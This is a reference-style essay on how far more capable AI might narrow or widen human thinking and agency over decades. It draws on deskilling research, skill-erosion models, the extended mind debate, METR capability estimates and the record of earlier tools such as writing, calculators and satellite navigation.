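# Long-run effects of advanced AI on human cognitive capacity and agency

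## What the question asks

Psychologists, philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people would affect human cognitive capacity and agency over decades and centuries. One question is whether people who live beside such systems would think less well or in fewer ways, or would come to have thoughts that are out of reach now. Another is whether people would still decide anything that matters, however well they think.

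People have long used tools to help them think. In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, the archaeologist Högberg (2026) traces the joint development of tools and minds back to stone tools about 3.3 million years old. He argues that the adaptability that carried humans through earlier changes will also shape their life with AI, though he calls the outcome unpredictable and offers no new data. Earlier tools mostly took over muscle work, memory and calculation. AI systems can also take over reasoning and choosing, so earlier tools are a limited guide to AI's effects.

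### Capacity and range

Cognitive capacity is what a person can do mentally without help, from general abilities such as reasoning to learned skills and knowledge. Cognitive range is the set of ideas, skills and ways of thinking that a person or a population can reach.

In chess, a player's cognitive capacity can fall while the range of ideas open to her grows. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) reports that it made entirely novel moves. Human players can study those moves, so they have more chess ideas to draw on. Now suppose that a club player has her computer analyse every position and stops working out variations herself. After some years she calculates worse at the board than she once did, even though she knows a wider range of ideas.

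If millions of pupils learn algebra from one excellent AI tutor, each may solve more problems alone, but methods the tutor never teaches may fall out of use. Researchers use the term homogenization for this loss of variety in a group's ideas or expression, which can happen even when each person's work improves.

What counts as "without assistance" is debatable, because defenders of the extended mind thesis consider tools used in the right way to be parts of a person's mind. The practical test is to take the tool away and see what the person can still do.

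Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Writing a shopping list is offloading, and so is asking an AI system to summarise a contract. Offloading can be harmless, because it frees attention for other things. Deskilling is the loss of a learned skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. A driver who follows satellite directions offloads navigation on every trip, but she is deskilled only if she can no longer find her way without them. Högberg asks how people might learn to notice that they have handed over something "that perhaps ought to remain internal". There is no settled answer, partly because it depends on which losses matter.

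Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge and skill built up by learning. A lawyer draws on crystallized intelligence when she recalls how courts have read a clause, and on fluid intelligence when she interprets a kind of contract that no court has seen. People can often relearn a lapsed skill, and may never miss one that machines perform well. A decline in fluid reasoning would be much more serious, since it would affect everything a person tries to learn or judge, including whether a machine's answer is right.

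### Agency and its four parts

Agency is the power to form one's own aims, choose between real options and have the choice affect what happens. Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, define it more broadly as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which also fits animals and machines. They break it into seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency and a person has a great deal.

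That list is useful for comparing people with machines, but it covers people's circumstances less well. Much of the long-run worry about people concerns these, since a person could keep all seven capacities in full and find that her decisions make no difference. For people, it helps to separate four parts of agency.

- Forming one's own aims: wanting things for reasons that one would stand by on reflection, and not merely because someone has steered the wanting.
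- Having real options: being able to take more than one course at a bearable cost.
- Having effects on the world: what happens differs according to what one chooses.
- Being needed: other people or institutions depend on one's work, knowledge or consent.

Suppose an AI system takes over a hospital pharmacist's work and the state then pays her a generous income. Her mind is as sharp as before. She still forms her own aims, and with money and free time she has options that a working week used to rule out. She affects her family, her choir and, slightly, the elections she votes in, but she no longer affects what patients receive. This may not trouble her while the income lasts. If a later government cuts it, she will have fewer options, and she cannot go on strike because nobody depends on her work.

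Being needed differs from the other three because a person can choose freely without it. It is included because people who are needed have leverage to defend the other three. This reasoning underlies the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

People can also lose another part of their agency, the forming of their own aims. Imagine a young engineer who is in demand at work and has plenty of money, but who takes her tastes, politics and plans from a persuasive AI assistant. She has options, her actions have effects, and her employer needs her, yet she may have stopped forming her own aims. That loss is hard to detect, even for her. People have always taken many of their aims from parents, friends and advertisers, so influence alone is weak evidence of it.

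### How capable AI systems are now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On a suite of mostly software and research-engineering tasks, METR (2026) put the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that measurement was getting harder still. Results are weaker where software cannot check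 the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Results on ordinary work are mixed too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday tasks of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

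"Far more capable" means that AI systems outdo people at nearly all mental work, including judgment, and do so reliably and cheaply. At present, a person who works with an AI agent usually adds something. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. If a system were far more capable, a person's corrections might make the result worse, which would remove the practical reason for keeping her involved. Where AI systems get their goals could also change. Chai and Railton observe that today's systems mostly receive their goals from people, much as a passenger names the destination and a driverless car works out the route. They add that nothing in the idea of agency requires this, since humans and other natural agents revise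 their final goals as well as their plans. Whether artificial systems will do the same is unknown.

It is also unclear how soon such systems might arrive. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published test scores as showing a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* instead uses records of work inside Google and OpenAI to calculate that agents there succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 and 16 minutes respectively, whereas extrapolation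 from benchmarks gives figures 41 and 33 times as long. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because METR's estimate rests largely on tasks that are easy to grade and Naam's on messier ones. Neither supports a confident date. The date matters less than the pace for effects over centuries, because the pace determines how long schools, laws and habits have to adjust.

### Three timescales

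Within one lifetime, a person can lose a skill after months of disuse or form a habit of asking a machine first. The brain also changes with what a person practises, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Deskilling happens on this timescale, as does a good deal of recovery, if the person still has a reason to practise and someone to learn from.

Cultural transmission is what one generation passes to the next through families, schools, books, institutions and now AI systems. A skill can disappear without any individual losing it, if the old practise it until they die and the young never learn it. Written records slow the loss, but only if people make the effort to understand them. Gains also accumulate over generations, as in mathematics, where each generation starts from its predecessors' results. Most claims about lost agency also concern this timescale, because jobs, laws and expectations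 about who decides change over decades.

Genetic change is far slower, because natural selection works only through differences in how many surviving children people have. Högberg describes research by Lombard, who concluded from genetic and archaeological data that certain human attentional capacities may have developed strongly from around 160,000 years ago and reached the modern range by about 100,000 years ago. That is 60,000 years, or 2,000 generations at thirty years each. As Högberg argues, this work is evidence against the popular notion of a fixed "Stone Age brain", but it gives no reason to expect inherited change to keep pace with AI. Relaxed selection, the weakening of natural selection on a trait that has come to matter less for survival and reproduction, would also take many generations to show, unless people altered their genes deliberately. Högberg mentions one possible faster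 route, epigenetic change, which affects how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. He says only that such changes may pass to later generations, and how far this happens in humans is contested.

AI has moved quickly by any of these measures. A child who started school when GPT-4 came out, in March 2023, is still in primary school. Most experiments on people who use AI last between a few minutes and a few months, so they can detect only the beginning of change within a lifetime. Researchers use historical comparisons and formal models to study cultural change, and evolutionary theory and the record of past species to study genetic change. Using a month-long trial as evidence about the year 2200 requires further assumptions, and people who accept the trial's results often disagree about those assumptions.

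### Four views and five disputed points

Two of the four main views concern thinking. One holds that advanced AI will narrow human thought, because people who hand over their reasoning lose the practice that keeps them capable and their ideas varied. The opposing view is that AI will widen human thought by giving people access to ideas and skills they would never have found unaided. The other two views concern agency. Some writers expect people to lose it once economies and governments no longer depend on them, even if their minds stay sharp. Others think people can keep it alongside far more capable systems, provided they design their institutions and machines to preserve it. A person can consistently expect wider thought and less agency, or the other way round.

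Five points divide them:

- whether relying on AI weakens the mind in general or only particular skills;
- whether AI makes human ideas more alike or adds new ones;
- whether a society can stop renewing its knowledge;
- what biological evolution does and does not show about minds that live beside more capable ones;
- how much people really decide today when AI is involved.

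## The case that artificial minds will narrow human thought

People who expect AI to narrow human thought need not suppose that the machines will be hostile or even mistaken. Their argument works best if the machines are good and cheap, because people then have the least reason to think for themselves. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. People develop mental abilities through effort and keep them through practice.
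2. Capable machines remove the occasion for that effort.
3. A generation that never acquired an ability cannot teach it to the next.
4. So ways of thinking disappear that nobody chose to give up.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, breaks the first, empirical step of the argument into three assumptions: learning needs practice, disuse causes forgetting, and learning needs some existing capability to build on. The last matters most for beginners, since a pupil who cannot add fractions will get little from practising algebra. Few psychologists would reject any of the three, but there is disagreement among them about whether disuse also damages abilities beyond the unused skill.

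The second step is a claim about incentives. People who could still write their own essays hand them to a machine because the result is better or quicker, and because classmates who do so get higher marks. In an interview with Eric Markowitz, the philosopher Susan Schneider says that incentives built into the systems themselves also push users towards dependency. Incentives vary from place to place, though, and a society can change them. For example, a university that examines students by conversation gives them a reason to learn to reason aloud, however good the machines are.

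The third step is empirical too, but nobody has yet been able to observe it with AI, because it takes a generation. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that when a medical trainee loses a skill through disuse, examiners can see the decline by looking at her earlier results, and renewed practice is in principle a simple remedy. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results for comparison and no skill to restore. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the same gap in companies. Junior staff who leave ideas, drafts and customer research to AI miss the work that would have formed their judgment, and nobody notices until a new kind of problem arises. If the company also tests its ideas on simulated customers, it loses the outside check that might have exposed the gap earlier.

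Skills can also be lost when junior workers keep their jobs but no longer work with experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, by working beside experts. Good methods spread because the best experts each teach several novices. Automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but it can lower later growth if it moves novices away from those experts. Technology that puts more novices beside the best experts raises later growth.

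The third step is weakest where it assumes that the teacher must be human. A machine that argues or calculates far better than people might also teach them to do it, so people could learn an ability that the previous generation lacked. They would still need a reason to spend years learning something the machine does better. Much of the argument therefore depends on the second step, and on whether schools and employers keep giving people such reasons.

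### A long argument through three generations

Building a long argument can mean keeping thirty pages of reasoning in mind, noticing on page twenty that the evidence undercuts a claim on page three, and going back to change the claim. A hypothetical history teacher born in 1980 learned to do this by writing bad essays that her tutors took apart. In her fifties, she lets an AI system draft her articles and becomes slower at arguing unaided. She notices because she remembers what she used to manage, and a summer of hard work would bring most of the ability back.

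Her pupil, born in 2015, has had an AI's help with every essay since he was twelve. He chooses a thesis, the AI finds and orders the evidence, and he reads the draft and asks for changes. He can tell a weak paragraph from a strong one, and his marks are better than hers were. But he has never spent a week finding out that his thesis was wrong. When he becomes a teacher, he teaches what he knows, which is how to commission an essay and judge it paragraph by paragraph.

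His pupils, born around 2045, can still find Darwin and Mill in the library, though they mostly read summaries. They know people used to work out such long arguments alone, much as people today know poets used to recite epics from memory, and they do not feel they lack anything. The first teacher wanted to save time and the second wanted good marks, but nobody in this story decided to give up long argument.

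If the machines are reliable, this loss may matter little day to day, but it would matter if a government published a 300-page, machine-written case for changing the constitution. Citizens of the third generation could check any paragraph but could not tell whether the whole argument was coherent. They could ask another machine, but they would then have to decide which machine to believe.

This scenario depends on every school making the same choice. Schneider told Markowitz that wealthier schools already ban smartphones or set oral exams, and she expects their students to be fine while others miss out on deeper training. Long argument might then survive as the habit of one social class rather than disappear, which would be a different kind of narrowing.

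### What the critics think is narrowing

The four steps concern lost ability, but some of the best-known critics have a different worry. Mark Bailey and Schneider fear for what they call the freedom to think. In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, they argue that disputes over Terminator-style machines distract people from harm to the mind itself. A person could suffer this harm without losing any skill, if something else were steering her conclusions.

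In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), Schneider describes how AI might narrow human thought without anyone intending it, a process she calls "intellectual leveling". In her account, a chatbot infers a user's personality from past conversations and adapts its tone and content to suit. Users with similar personalities who ask similar questions then reach similar conclusions, though each feels they have made their own discovery. They post these conclusions online, developers train the next models on the posts, and the range of ideas shrinks further.

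Her evidence is uneven. Research shows that language models can predict personality from text, but for the claim that users converge, she relies mainly on transcripts that worried users have emailed to her. She concedes that these are few and mostly about chatbot consciousness. Her mechanism would also produce clusters more readily than uniformity. If the chatbot treats different personalities differently, people of one type may become more alike while the differences between types widen. She allows for this when she mentions polarisation. Measurements of variety in AI-assisted work test the idea more directly than her transcripts do.

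Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, worries that over the longer run people will get used to each small change. She lists pressures that could together diminish human agency, including trust in chatbot companions that make things up and persuasion techniques borrowed from social media. She notes that younger people will not remember life before smartphones and social media, and that today's children may grow up with chatbots close at hand. They would have no earlier experience of their own for comparison. She does not regard the outcome as fixed, and she wants independent audits and chatbots that present the best version of the opposing view. Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025) also treats the harm as conditional. It describes a future in which hidden ranking rules and flattering prompts dull people's judgment, and it proposes transparency and competition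 to prevent that.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the narrowing begins with the way people describe themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she objects to the word "superhuman". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio uses it for a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at economically valuable work. Vallor replies that such a system exceeds humans only if being human consists of completing tasks. Playing with a child and making a work of art have no efficient solution. She argues that once people accept this narrower description of themselves, they stop cultivating whatever it leaves out. She thinks this already happens in many schools when they train pupils to produce the expected answer to a test question.

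When Vallor put the point to Bengio at a conference in 2023, he asked whether she thought her brain was not a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations. Her complaint is about what people now count as intelligence, so it could be sound even if he is right about what machines could do in principle. Her causal claim is weaker. Employers treated workers as inefficient machines long before AI, as she says herself, so it is hard to tell how much harm the new word adds. Her argument does identify a way to lose abilities without the second step, since a school can drop an ability from its curriculum even if no pupil has handed it to a machine.

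In *AI's growing threat to challenging ideas*, the philosopher Armin Schulz argues that language models lean towards conventional ideas because they are structured to reproduce the average output of people who use a language. In his account, human thought instead advances when people adopt a concept such as "institutional corruption", learn from others how to apply it, alter it slightly and pass it on, so that concepts and abilities improve one another. If most people learned their concepts from a system that gave them the standard usage, they would make fewer of these small alterations. The Brains Blog's *Distinctively Human* gives as a related reason that language models process the form of language but lack the experience that human concepts connect with.

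"Average" fairly describes a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, which can lead the models away from common usage, much as AlphaZero departed from human chess. Schulz's argument is therefore stronger for questions that nobody can score, such as what should count as corruption, than for chess or mathematics. His warning of stifled progress also applies only if AI continues to depend on language models without bodies, and systems of the next century may work quite differently.

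### Why it might be hard to go back

Even if people came to regret the loss, they might be unable to reverse it, because where a society ends up can depend on the route it took as well as on present conditions (path dependence). *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) shows how this could happen in a simple model. Each person works either with AI or without it. Unaided work is worth the person's skill, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. AI-assisted work is worth a fixed amount, *b*, whatever her skill. Her skill rises towards 1 while she works unaided and decays towards 0 while she relies on AI. From time to time she looks at someone else and tends to copy them if they are doing better.

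A population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is greater than 1, meaning that AI-assisted work beats expert work. A population that has lost its skill returns to unaided work only if *b* falls below a much lower threshold, roughly ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ compares how fast skills change with how often people switch their way of working. When ρ is 0.4, the more exact threshold is 0.32, and if *b* is between 0.32 and 1, either population keeps working as it already does. If a period of low prices raised *b* from 0.8 to 1.1 for long enough, experts would adopt AI and keep relying on it after *b* fell back to 0.8.

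The gap arises because a person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill. Her work is poor, so nobody copies her, and she may go back to AI before she improves. Anyone she does persuade also starts with almost no skill. The return threshold depends on how quickly people relearn the skill, not on how quickly they lost it.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar trap for a single learner. She delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does, and delegating erodes her skill. She ends up either fully skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant, and a small difference at the start can decide which. Beginners are the most vulnerable, because even modest delegation can tip them towards reliance. Better AI makes the unskilled outcome more likely. If the AI were perfect, her reliance would grow at every level of skill short of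 perfection.

A fixed quota of unaided work removes the trap in this model, but it may not preserve much skill. If a learner always delegates a share *p* of her tasks, her skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With *p* at 80% and Huang and Vishnoi's default Δ of 2, she keeps about 11% of full skill. *The enrichment paradox*, by contrast, reports that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability. In Huang and Vishnoi's formula, that quota preserves more than half of full skill only if Δ is below 0.25. A legislator setting a quota would therefore need to know how fast people forget the skill relative to how fast they learn it.

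These are models, not observations, and Lambiotte's omits factors that could make recovery easier or harder than it suggests. His people never plan ahead, whereas a real society that regretted its dependence could pay people to relearn. But they also relearn by practice alone, at the same speed whether or not anyone is left to teach them, so a society that had also lost its teachers would find it harder to recover than his thresholds suggest.

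### Practice for its own sake

The main objection to the whole argument is that people keep practising what they value. Vallor, who wants to resist the narrowing, finds this encouraging. She recalls the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that cooking revived as a creative and social practice after the microwave arrived, and that the treadmill did not end outdoor running. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

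These activities become enjoyable sooner than many mental abilities do. A beginner can cook something worth eating on the first day, and a new runner notices progress within weeks. Long argument takes years to become enjoyable, and most people who can now manage it spent those years practising because a school made them. An ability is likely to survive across a population on enjoyment alone if the pleasure comes early and daily life offers frequent chances to practise. Otherwise, it needs an institution that requires it of nearly everyone, as schools require reading. Without either, it survives only among enthusiasts. Composing Latin verse, for example, was once a routine exercise in English public schools, and now a few people do it for pleasure.

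Enthusiasts can preserve an ability even as most people get worse at it, and they can teach anyone who asks. That would be enough for Latin verse. But if every juror and voter needs to be able to judge a long argument, a few thousand hobbyists cannot do it for them.

Enthusiasts might also bring an ability back. In Lambiotte's model, the direction of change depends on the average skill of the people who still work unaided, so a small group of experts can win others over, but only while their work is worth more than AI-assisted work. Once AI outperforms every expert, nobody has a practical reason to copy the enthusiasts, who then have to recruit people who want the ability for its own sake.

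## The case that artificial minds will widen human thought

People who expect AI to widen human thought can accept that some unaided skills will fade. They claim that people will gain more ideas and abilities than they lose, as happened when writing replaced memorised epics. Defenders of the extended mind thesis doubt that a skill is lost at all when it moves into a tool that has become part of its user's mind.

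### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can turn a shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but needs about 1,000 to imagine turning it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a process in the brain did that job, people would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that the rotation on the screen is part of the player's thinking.

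Their best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there as well. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers think the same holds for Otto, because the entry in his notebook guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They pick out four features of his case:

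- Constant use: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic acceptance: he trusts what he reads there without checking it.
- Past acceptance: he consciously accepted the information once, and wrote it down for that reason.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" (1998) discusses four criteria for counting information stored outside the head as part of a person's beliefs. They consider one of these, past acceptance of the information, debatable and the other three crucial. They expected the internet to fail several of the criteria, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting.

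The main objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a person's thinking because it is connected to her, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. A nerve is connected to the muscle it controls, but it is not part of the muscle. In their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, and they propose that cognition must involve "non-derived content", or meaning that does not rest on social convention. The words in Otto's notebook refer to a museum only because English speakers use them that way, whereas the meaning of Inga's brain states does not depend on convention. As Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Adams and Aizawa accept that cognition could extend beyond the brain and deny only that it does.

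A defender can reply that no single neuron believes anything about museums either, and that the claim is about Otto and his notebook as a whole. Adams and Aizawa also admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive. Some of their evidence is outdated, since they cite language, face recognition and driving as things that brains are suited for and consumer devices are not, and machines now do all three. But machines may still do them quite differently from brains, and that difference is what matters to Adams and Aizawa.

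The dispute matters less for the long run than it might seem, because both sides can agree that Otto finds the museum with his notebook and may get lost without it.

### An AI that reasons for its user

In 2025 Clark applied the thesis to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that such systems can in principle be part of a person's mind, and that people therefore need what he calls extended cognitive hygiene, which means taking as much care over the mental work they hand to a machine as over what they let into their own heads. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask instead whether a chatbot that retrieves passages from Clark's writings has an extended mind of its own. They conclude that it does not, which leaves open whether a chatbot can extend its user's mind.

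Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an AI system and asks it whether to sell his house. The system weighs his pension, his health and local prices, and recommends selling. If he carries it everywhere and consults it about everything, it meets the conditions of constant use and easy access, just as the notebook did.

The condition of automatic acceptance is harder to meet. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a language model used well fails it, because a sensible user does not accept the model's answers unchecked. They cite research from 2024 in which models tended to report 80 to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. A far more reliable system might deserve automatic acceptance. But Clark's advice about hygiene is then in tension with his own condition, because the more carefully Otto checks the system, the less it resembles his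 memory.

The recommendation to sell does not meet the condition of past acceptance, because it is new to Otto, while the notebook held only what he had put there. Dropping this condition, as Clark and Chalmers allow, creates a worse problem. Even before asking, Otto would believe that he should sell his house, along with every other conclusion the system would reach if asked. It is more plausible that his stored notes are already his beliefs and that a new conclusion becomes a belief only when he accepts it.

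The reasoning that produced the conclusion might still count as part of his thinking, as the rotating shape does in Tetris, depending on how closely he is involved. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) distinguish three ways of using a machine, which translation illustrates. A person who has the machine translate a whole novel has externalised the work. Someone who translates with it sentence by sentence, correcting its mistakes and learning where it is weak, has extended her abilities, and the result can be better than either could produce alone. If she studies its elegant solutions until she can produce similar ones herself, she has internalised them.

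Only internalising a method raises a person's cognitive capacity. Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as something whose whole benefit, or more, disappears when it is removed. The loss exceeds the benefit when the person's own abilities have atrophied, leaving her worse off than before she had the tool. But an extender lets her use methods she could never carry out in her head, because she needs to learn only how to operate the system.

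Clark and Chalmers do not think occasional separation from a tool disqualifies it from being part of the mind, since people also lose the use of their brains when they sleep. The long-term risk is that a company may alter an AI system, raise its price or withdraw it, whereas Otto's notebook changes only when someone writes in it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If AI systems become parts of minds, their suppliers will be able to interfere with millions of people in this way.

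### What happened with earlier tools

People have feared for their minds before, and the optimists' best evidence is that so little of what they feared came true.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered the invention of writing to an Egyptian king, Thamus, who predicted that learners would neglect their memories and seem wise without being so. The effect of writing is hard to isolate because most people who can read have also been to school. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole partly avoided this problem by studying the Vai people of Liberia, many of whom learned a local script outside school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that these readers did better at certain tasks similar to how they used the script, but showed no general advantage in reasoning. Such tests would not measure writing's largest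 benefits, which came from letting each generation build on what earlier ones had worked out. This widened the range of human ideas even if it left individual minds much as they were.

Parents and teachers feared that children with calculators would never learn arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues cite two reassuring meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally improved at pencil-and-paper work. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found the clearest gains when pupils could also use calculators in the test. When they could not, the results were mixed but showed no overall harm. Teachers in most of these classrooms went on teaching arithmetic,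 so the studies show that children can learn it while using calculators, but provide little evidence about children who have only the calculator.

Search engines raised a fear closer to the one in the *Phaedrus*. *Mindware* mentions the writer Nicholas Carr among those who warned people against relying too heavily on computers to think for them. In a well-known 2011 study, Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remembered information less well when they expected to be able to look it up later. Margondai and colleagues decline to use the study as evidence because parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate.

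The evidence of loss is somewhat better for satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they navigated unaided. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that heavier use was associated with a steeper decline. Thirteen people are too few to settle much, but the result is consistent with deskilling in the one ability the device replaced.

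Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults to look for wider cognitive damage from digital technology. Those who used it had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that everyday technology damages cognition, but it does not prove that technology protects it, because people in the early stages of decline may stop using their devices. These adults also grew up and were educated before the technology existed, so the studies cannot show how it affects people who have had it since childhood.

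### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Sceptics reply that earlier tools stored or transmitted thoughts, whereas AI does the thinking. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that writing and calculation mostly reorganised mental work without causing decline. They argue that generative AI is different in kind because it explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. Margondai and colleagues make a similar point about composing an argument, but call it a hypothesis with early and limited support.

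The contrast is too sharp. A calculator does arithmetic, which is a form of inference, and a navigation device compares routes and chooses one. Books have always supplied finished reasoning too. A student who reads Euclid does not have to invent the proofs. Many people also leave legal reasoning to lawyers.

A better version of the reply concerns what remains for the person to do. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum answers the question, and a driver with satellite navigation still decides where to go and whether the trip is worthwhile. Each tool took over one layer of the work, and people went on practising the layer above it. A sufficiently capable AI could take over the sum, the choice of sum and the judgment of whether the question was worth asking. No earlier tool did all of that, so their good record is weak evidence about a system that does.

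AI may also enter earlier in thought. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts pen and paper, which leave the writer as the organising centre of the work, with a language model, which comes closer to her intentions. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024) uses the word "midtended" for this middle ground between extending a mind and forming an intention. For example, a novelist has a vague sense that a scene should end badly, and the system offers five endings before she has decided what "badly" means. One of them may be better than anything she would have reached herself, but she may also settle for it and never discover what she had been trying to say.

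Gutoreva and colleagues think people can use AI without giving up their judgment. They see the danger in "unstructured delegation", and they want systems that signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources while people keep responsibility for goals and values. This design makes sense for systems that still need human judgment. If AI outperforms people at judgment too, the design will need another justification, such as the value of understanding one's own decisions.

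### The space of possible minds

The most ambitious argument for widening starts from the idea that human minds are only one of many possible kinds, and it does not depend on AI being a good tool. The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers should map a "space of possible minds" instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without. Two minds can differ in what they sense, how they store information, how much they can consider at once and what they notice easily. Humans and other animals occupy part of this space, and engineers can build systems elsewhere in it.

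In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, the biologist Michael Levin calls humans and today's AIs "just two data points" on a spectrum of intelligent beings. He argues that people are bad at recognising intelligence in unfamiliar settings because their senses evolved to follow objects moving through three-dimensional space. He says cells solve problems in a space of possible body shapes, which people find hard to picture. Experimenters can induce a frog to regrow a leg with a 24-hour treatment, after which the cells continue for a year and a half without further intervention. Biologists who expected to control each step would have been less likely to try this. Levin says that trying to understand such systems is close to learning to communicate with an alien mind.

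On this argument, an AI whose strengths differ from those of humans could find ideas that people have missed and present them in a form people can learn. Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe AI in this role as a teacher or discoverer that contributes new concepts to human culture. Chess and Go players have already learned from machines.

Today's language models may be poor candidates for widening human thought, since they learn from human writing and, as Levin says, imitate people. A system that learned from its own experiments, or from data that human senses can't register, might be less like a human mind. The less a mind resembles ours, the more of its ideas will be new to us, but the fewer of them we may be able to follow. The most useful artificial minds may therefore be moderately different from ours, or very different but exceptionally good at teaching.

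### Originating, understanding and verifying

Originating an idea means coming up with it, understanding it means being able to explain it and use it in new cases, and verifying it means establishing that it is correct. People can often do one of these without being able to do another. Very few people could have invented calculus, but millions of teenagers have learned it. Most adults can understand the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but no mathematician has proved it. Anyone with a pencil can verify that 89 times 97 is 8,633, though finding those two factors from 8,633 alone would take longer.

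The case for widening is strongest for ideas that people can understand but would not have come up with themselves. Education already consists almost entirely of teaching students such ideas. If AI systems produce many more of them and teach them well, the range of human thought will grow even if no human ever again has the best new idea in any field.

Verifying an idea gives people less than understanding it. A proof-checking program can confirm every line of a long proof, including one produced by an AI, even if no mathematician understands why the theorem is true. Engineers could safely rely on the theorem, but it would add little to the ways people can think. Many ideas cannot even be verified. There is no such check for a new theory of justice, so people who could not understand it would have to take it on trust or set it aside.

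There may also be ideas that no human can understand, however good the teacher. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys are closed to the idea of an electron, and McGinn argued that people are also closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison fails because people can ask about consciousness, whereas a monkey cannot even understand the question about electrons. He is right about that difference, but being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer.

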